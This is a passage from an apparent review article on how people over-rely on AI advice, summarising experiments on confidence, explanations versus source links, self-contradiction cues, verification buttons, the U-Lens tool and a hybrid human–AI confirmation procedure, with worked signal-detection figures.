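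Immediate feedback on each answer weakened the effect. When people received it, their confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's in the last stage than in the first. Every participant saw the AI's confidence, so some of the change may have come from practice. Still, the result gives designers a reason to ask users how confident they are before showing them the AI's confidence.

### Wrong answers that make people sure

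An AI's answer can change people's confidence much more when they start with little idea of the answer themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. Participants in the five experiments could always decline to answer. Some had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

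When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, so some must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People without AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with AI declined at most 6%.

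Three of the experiments also tested paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one. One of these showed a reminder of the stakes with every question. People then consulted the AI less often, and those with access to it raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%. But they still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% among people who faced the same stakes without AI. At those rates, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions and someone without it about 3 cents. Results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

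Marcoccia and colleagues made the advice wrong on purpose, so they could measure overreliance but not whether people could tell good advice from bad. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often got most of the questions right, so accepting their answers would have been more sensible. Still, people reported confidence of 76 out of 100 in answers that were almost always wrong, which shows that confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy after someone has read a fluent reply.

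*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people whose confidence fell when AI advice contradicted their judgment. It fell most among those who rejected the advice, so someone who correctly rejects a bad answer may feel less sure afterwards than someone who accepts it.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

If an AI's answer affects how sure people feel, they might do better to think about the question before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They found that cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think for themselves, could reduce overreliance, but people rated the experience of using them less favourably.

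Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their second experiment. People who had to explain why they might be wrong were more accurate and better calibrated, but they found the task more complex and mentally demanding and tended to like it less. The experiment involved no AI advice, so it can't show whether such reflection helps people choose when to follow an AI.

Less overreliance doesn't settle that question either, because people who answer first may keep their answer whatever the advice, as they mostly did in the hotel-review experiment. A designer who adds this step should also measure how much good advice it leads people to reject.

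### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Thinking harder is of limited use to people who don't know the subject. They need evidence, which a chatbot can provide as an explanation or as links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both with 308 people. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing an AI's answer. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

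The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the published rates of agreement.

| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (H) | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers followed (F) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| Confidence when the AI was right (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
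| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

With neither aid, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, so d′ is negative. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the AI's wrong answers often matched people's own guesses.

Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, raising acceptance by 11 percentage points for right answers and by about 5 for wrong ones. Sources shown without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, a significant difference in effect. Discrimination between right and wrong answers improved by about 0.5. This is some of the clearest evidence that adding something to a chatbot's answer can help people tell whether the answer is right.

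Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people opened one, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, for a d′ (a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones) of about 0.6. When sources were available but they opened none, they accepted 75% and 76%, for a d′ of about zero. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Even those who opened a source accepted most of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. Links to irrelevant or invented pages could make matters worse by making an answer seem more credible than it is.

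The best combination depends on how accurate the AI is. In the experiment, where the AI was right 50% of the time, people made the most good decisions with sources alone. If the AI were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people would make 69 good decisions in 100 with sources alone and 74 with sources and explanations, because they would accept more of the AI's answers with both.

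An explanation can also reveal an error by contradicting itself. One answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Nineteen participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it contradicted itself.

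These contradictions were in the model's original text. They occurred in only three of the 12 wrong explanations and none of the right ones. The three questions with contradictions may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer over a minor slip. But in this set of answers, a contradiction was a reliable warning, and people needed no outside knowledge to use it. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions that readers might miss in a longer text.

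### Getting people to check

Many people don't open links, so designers have tried making checks harder to overlook. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people. Each participant gave one prompt to a supposed health assistant, which replied with false information. In one example, it said ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

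The assistant also came with one of four verification options: none, a small icon warning of possible errors, an optional button for checking the information, or the same button as a required step. Nearly half of the people with the optional button clicked it. Trust in the assistant fell only among people who clicked a button, so the icon alone did not lower it.

People who checked were also less likely to accept the false claims, but those who clicked the optional button may have been more doubtful to begin with. Every answer in the experiment was false, so general suspicion would have produced the same result as an ability to spot errors. A test that included true answers would show whether people regain their trust when a check supports the assistant.

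People reading a long answer must also decide what to check. Mei and colleagues built U-Lens to help them. It marks doubtful details and relations between statements, ranks them, and explains how each might be wrong and how to check it. For example, it might warn that a biography has mixed up two cities and suggest a question to look up. In their experiment, 18 people used U-Lens on one text and a simpler display on another. The simpler display used the same underlying estimates to label each sentence as having low, medium or high support. With each display, participants made five checks and prepared the text for a teammate.

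| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks (of 5) spent on text without an error | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

U-Lens helped people find where to look, but it is less clear that it helped them judge what was true. People using it almost always checked something that was wrong. Their judgments about what they checked improved by ten points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain.

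Thirteen participants said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would otherwise have accepted. But six worried that it broke up their reading, and one said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". Errors that U-Lens fails to mark could therefore become harder to catch, and the count of wasted checks wouldn't show this because it includes only what people chose to check.

### Judging separately

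A more radical approach hides the AI's answer from people. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer the same question independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides between the two options.

The researchers recombined over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people from ten existing datasets, which covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had answered without AI and worked out what the procedure would have decided. They compared these results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

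The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. The difference comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed, about a third of the total. The table shows the results for those cases. Its d′ and c values and last three rows are calculated from the published averages.

| | Person with AI advice | Second person decides |
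|---|---|---|
| AI's right answers adopted | 34% | 71% |
| AI's wrong answers adopted | 20% | 53% |
| d′ | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| c | 0.63 | −0.31 |
| Right decisions when the AI was right (21 in 100 cases) | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong (13 in 100 cases) | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Total right decisions in these 34 cases | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers, both when the AI was wrong (80% of cases) and when it was right (66%), so the first figure alone would overstate how well they judged the advice. The second person agreed with the AI far more often in both situations. The procedure therefore accepted many more of the AI's errors, but it still did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements. At these rates, it does better than advice as long as the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements.

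Berger and colleagues conclude that people with advice can't distinguish right from wrong suggestions well enough and also use too little of the advice. They express this in a formula. If a person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees, then accuracy with advice is:

ah + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + a(1 − h)H

H and F are the shares of right and wrong conflicting answers that the person adopts. With a second person of equal ability, accuracy is:

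ah + h²(1 − a) + ah(1 − h)

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the average H and F from the table give 75% accuracy with advice and 83% with the second person. To reach 83% while still rejecting 80% of the wrong answers, a person with advice would have to adopt 64% of the right ones, which means a d′ of about 1.2.

The formula assumes that people and the AI make independent errors, but they often fail on the same cases. This is why the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. Even so, the formula correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

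It also shows that the remedy depends on the task. In one set of hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have matched the procedure just by accepting more advice. In a set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so people could have matched the procedure only by getting much better at telling right advice from wrong.

Adding explanations to the advice rarely made it as effective as the procedure. Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with 16 versions of explained advice, and it did better than 11, about as well as two and worse than three. Those three all came from the hotel reviews, where a second person could do little better than chance. The second person's ability matters elsewhere too. People of every skill level did better with the procedure than with advice if the second person was average or good, but worse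 if the second person was weak.

The main drawback is extra work. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At the average rate, 100 cases take about 33 more human judgments and produce four or five more right decisions, or about seven extra judgments per additional right decision. The comparison is also between one person with advice and a procedure that can use two people, so some of the gain may come from the second opinion.

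By the table's averages, following the AI in every disagreement would also give 21 right decisions out of 34, without a second person. The procedure's advantage is that a human supports every final decision, which law or ethics sometimes requires. The procedure is less suitable for everyday chatbot use, because people usually ask a chatbot about things they can't answer themselves.

The procedure barely changes d′, so it succeeds because people accept a good AI more often. There is stronger evidence that clickable sources improve discrimination, particularly when people open them. Contradictions are a promising cue, but researchers still need to test them on right answers. Practice with feedback improved people's own answers more clearly than their choice of when to follow the AI. U-Lens made checking more efficient but has not been shown to improve judgment. The evidence so far shows that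 thinking first and verification buttons make people put in more effort and act more cautiously, which may still be worthwhile when a wrong answer could do serious harm.
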